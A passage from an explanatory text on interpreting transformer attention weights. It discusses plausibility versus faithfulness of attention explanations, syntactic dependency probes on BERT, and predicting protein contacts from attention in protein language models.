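The other methods included rollout and averaged attention from the last layer. Some of the network's advantage may come from being able to mark more tokens in some texts than in others. The other methods had to mark a fixed number in every text, such as three for film reviews.

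A more important limit is that the network learned to imitate people's choices, so the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The network can succeed by learning which attention patterns usually accompany words like "terrible", whether or not BERT relied on those words. Mihaila defends this standard, arguing that ablations create unnatural text, that a model can compensate for missing words, and that explanations in medicine and law need to make sense to people. But a convincing explanation that doesn't match the model's computation could be especially harmful there, because it would give users unjustified confidence.

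For pairs of words, annotated grammar provides a standard. In addition to testing single heads, Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends. It scores a candidate pair as

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k} \left(w_k A^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k A^{(k)}_{ji}\right)$$

with two learned coefficients for each of BERT's 144 heads, one per direction. This classifier was right for 61% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. A weighted sum can therefore bring together grammatical information that no single head holds.

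A second version, which also used word vectors from outside BERT, reached 77%. But word vectors and the distance between words gave 58% without attention weights, so much of the grammatical knowledge in that version need not come from BERT's attention. The more a trained combination can learn on its own, the less its accuracy reveals about the attention weights. Clark and colleagues' first classifier can learn little grammar by itself because it has only 288 coefficients and no access to the words.

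In protein models, attention weights can be checked against physical contacts between amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. In *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) tested whether attention weights reveal these contacts. Their models had learned only to predict hidden amino acids, much as BERT learned to predict hidden words.

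Contact is symmetric, so they added each head's weights in the two directions to get a single value $S_{ij}$ per pair. They then corrected for positions that receive or give a lot of attention in general:

$$S_{ij} - \frac{S_i S_j}{S}$$

Here $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the totals for the two positions and $S$ is the total for the whole map. Suppose a pair has a value of 0.5 in a map with a total of 20. If the positions' totals are 2 and 3, the expected value is 0.3 and the corrected score is 0.2. If the totals are 5 and 4, the expected value is 1 and the score is −0.5. The correction therefore lowers the scores of pairs that include an attention sink.

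Rao and colleagues then used a logistic regression with one coefficient per head to predict which pairs touch. They fitted it to 20 proteins with known structures and tested it on more than 14,000 others. For a protein of $L$ amino acids, they checked the $L$ highest-scoring pairs among those at least 24 positions apart. With their best model, about 41% of these pairs were real contacts, compared with 39% for an established method that needs many related proteins as input. With so few training proteins and only one coefficient per head, the regression could hardly have learned protein structure by itself. This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about real relations between pairs, provided that the analyst corrects each head's map and weights the heads separately.

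Even so, accurate contacts don't prove that the model uses the link between two positions in its predictions. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* by replacing each amino acid in turn with every alternative and recording how the model's predictions changed at all other positions. The pattern of changes revealed contacts without fitting to known structures. Because a protein model makes a prediction at every position, this test directly measures how one position affects the model's prediction at another, while the regression infers the relation from attention weights.
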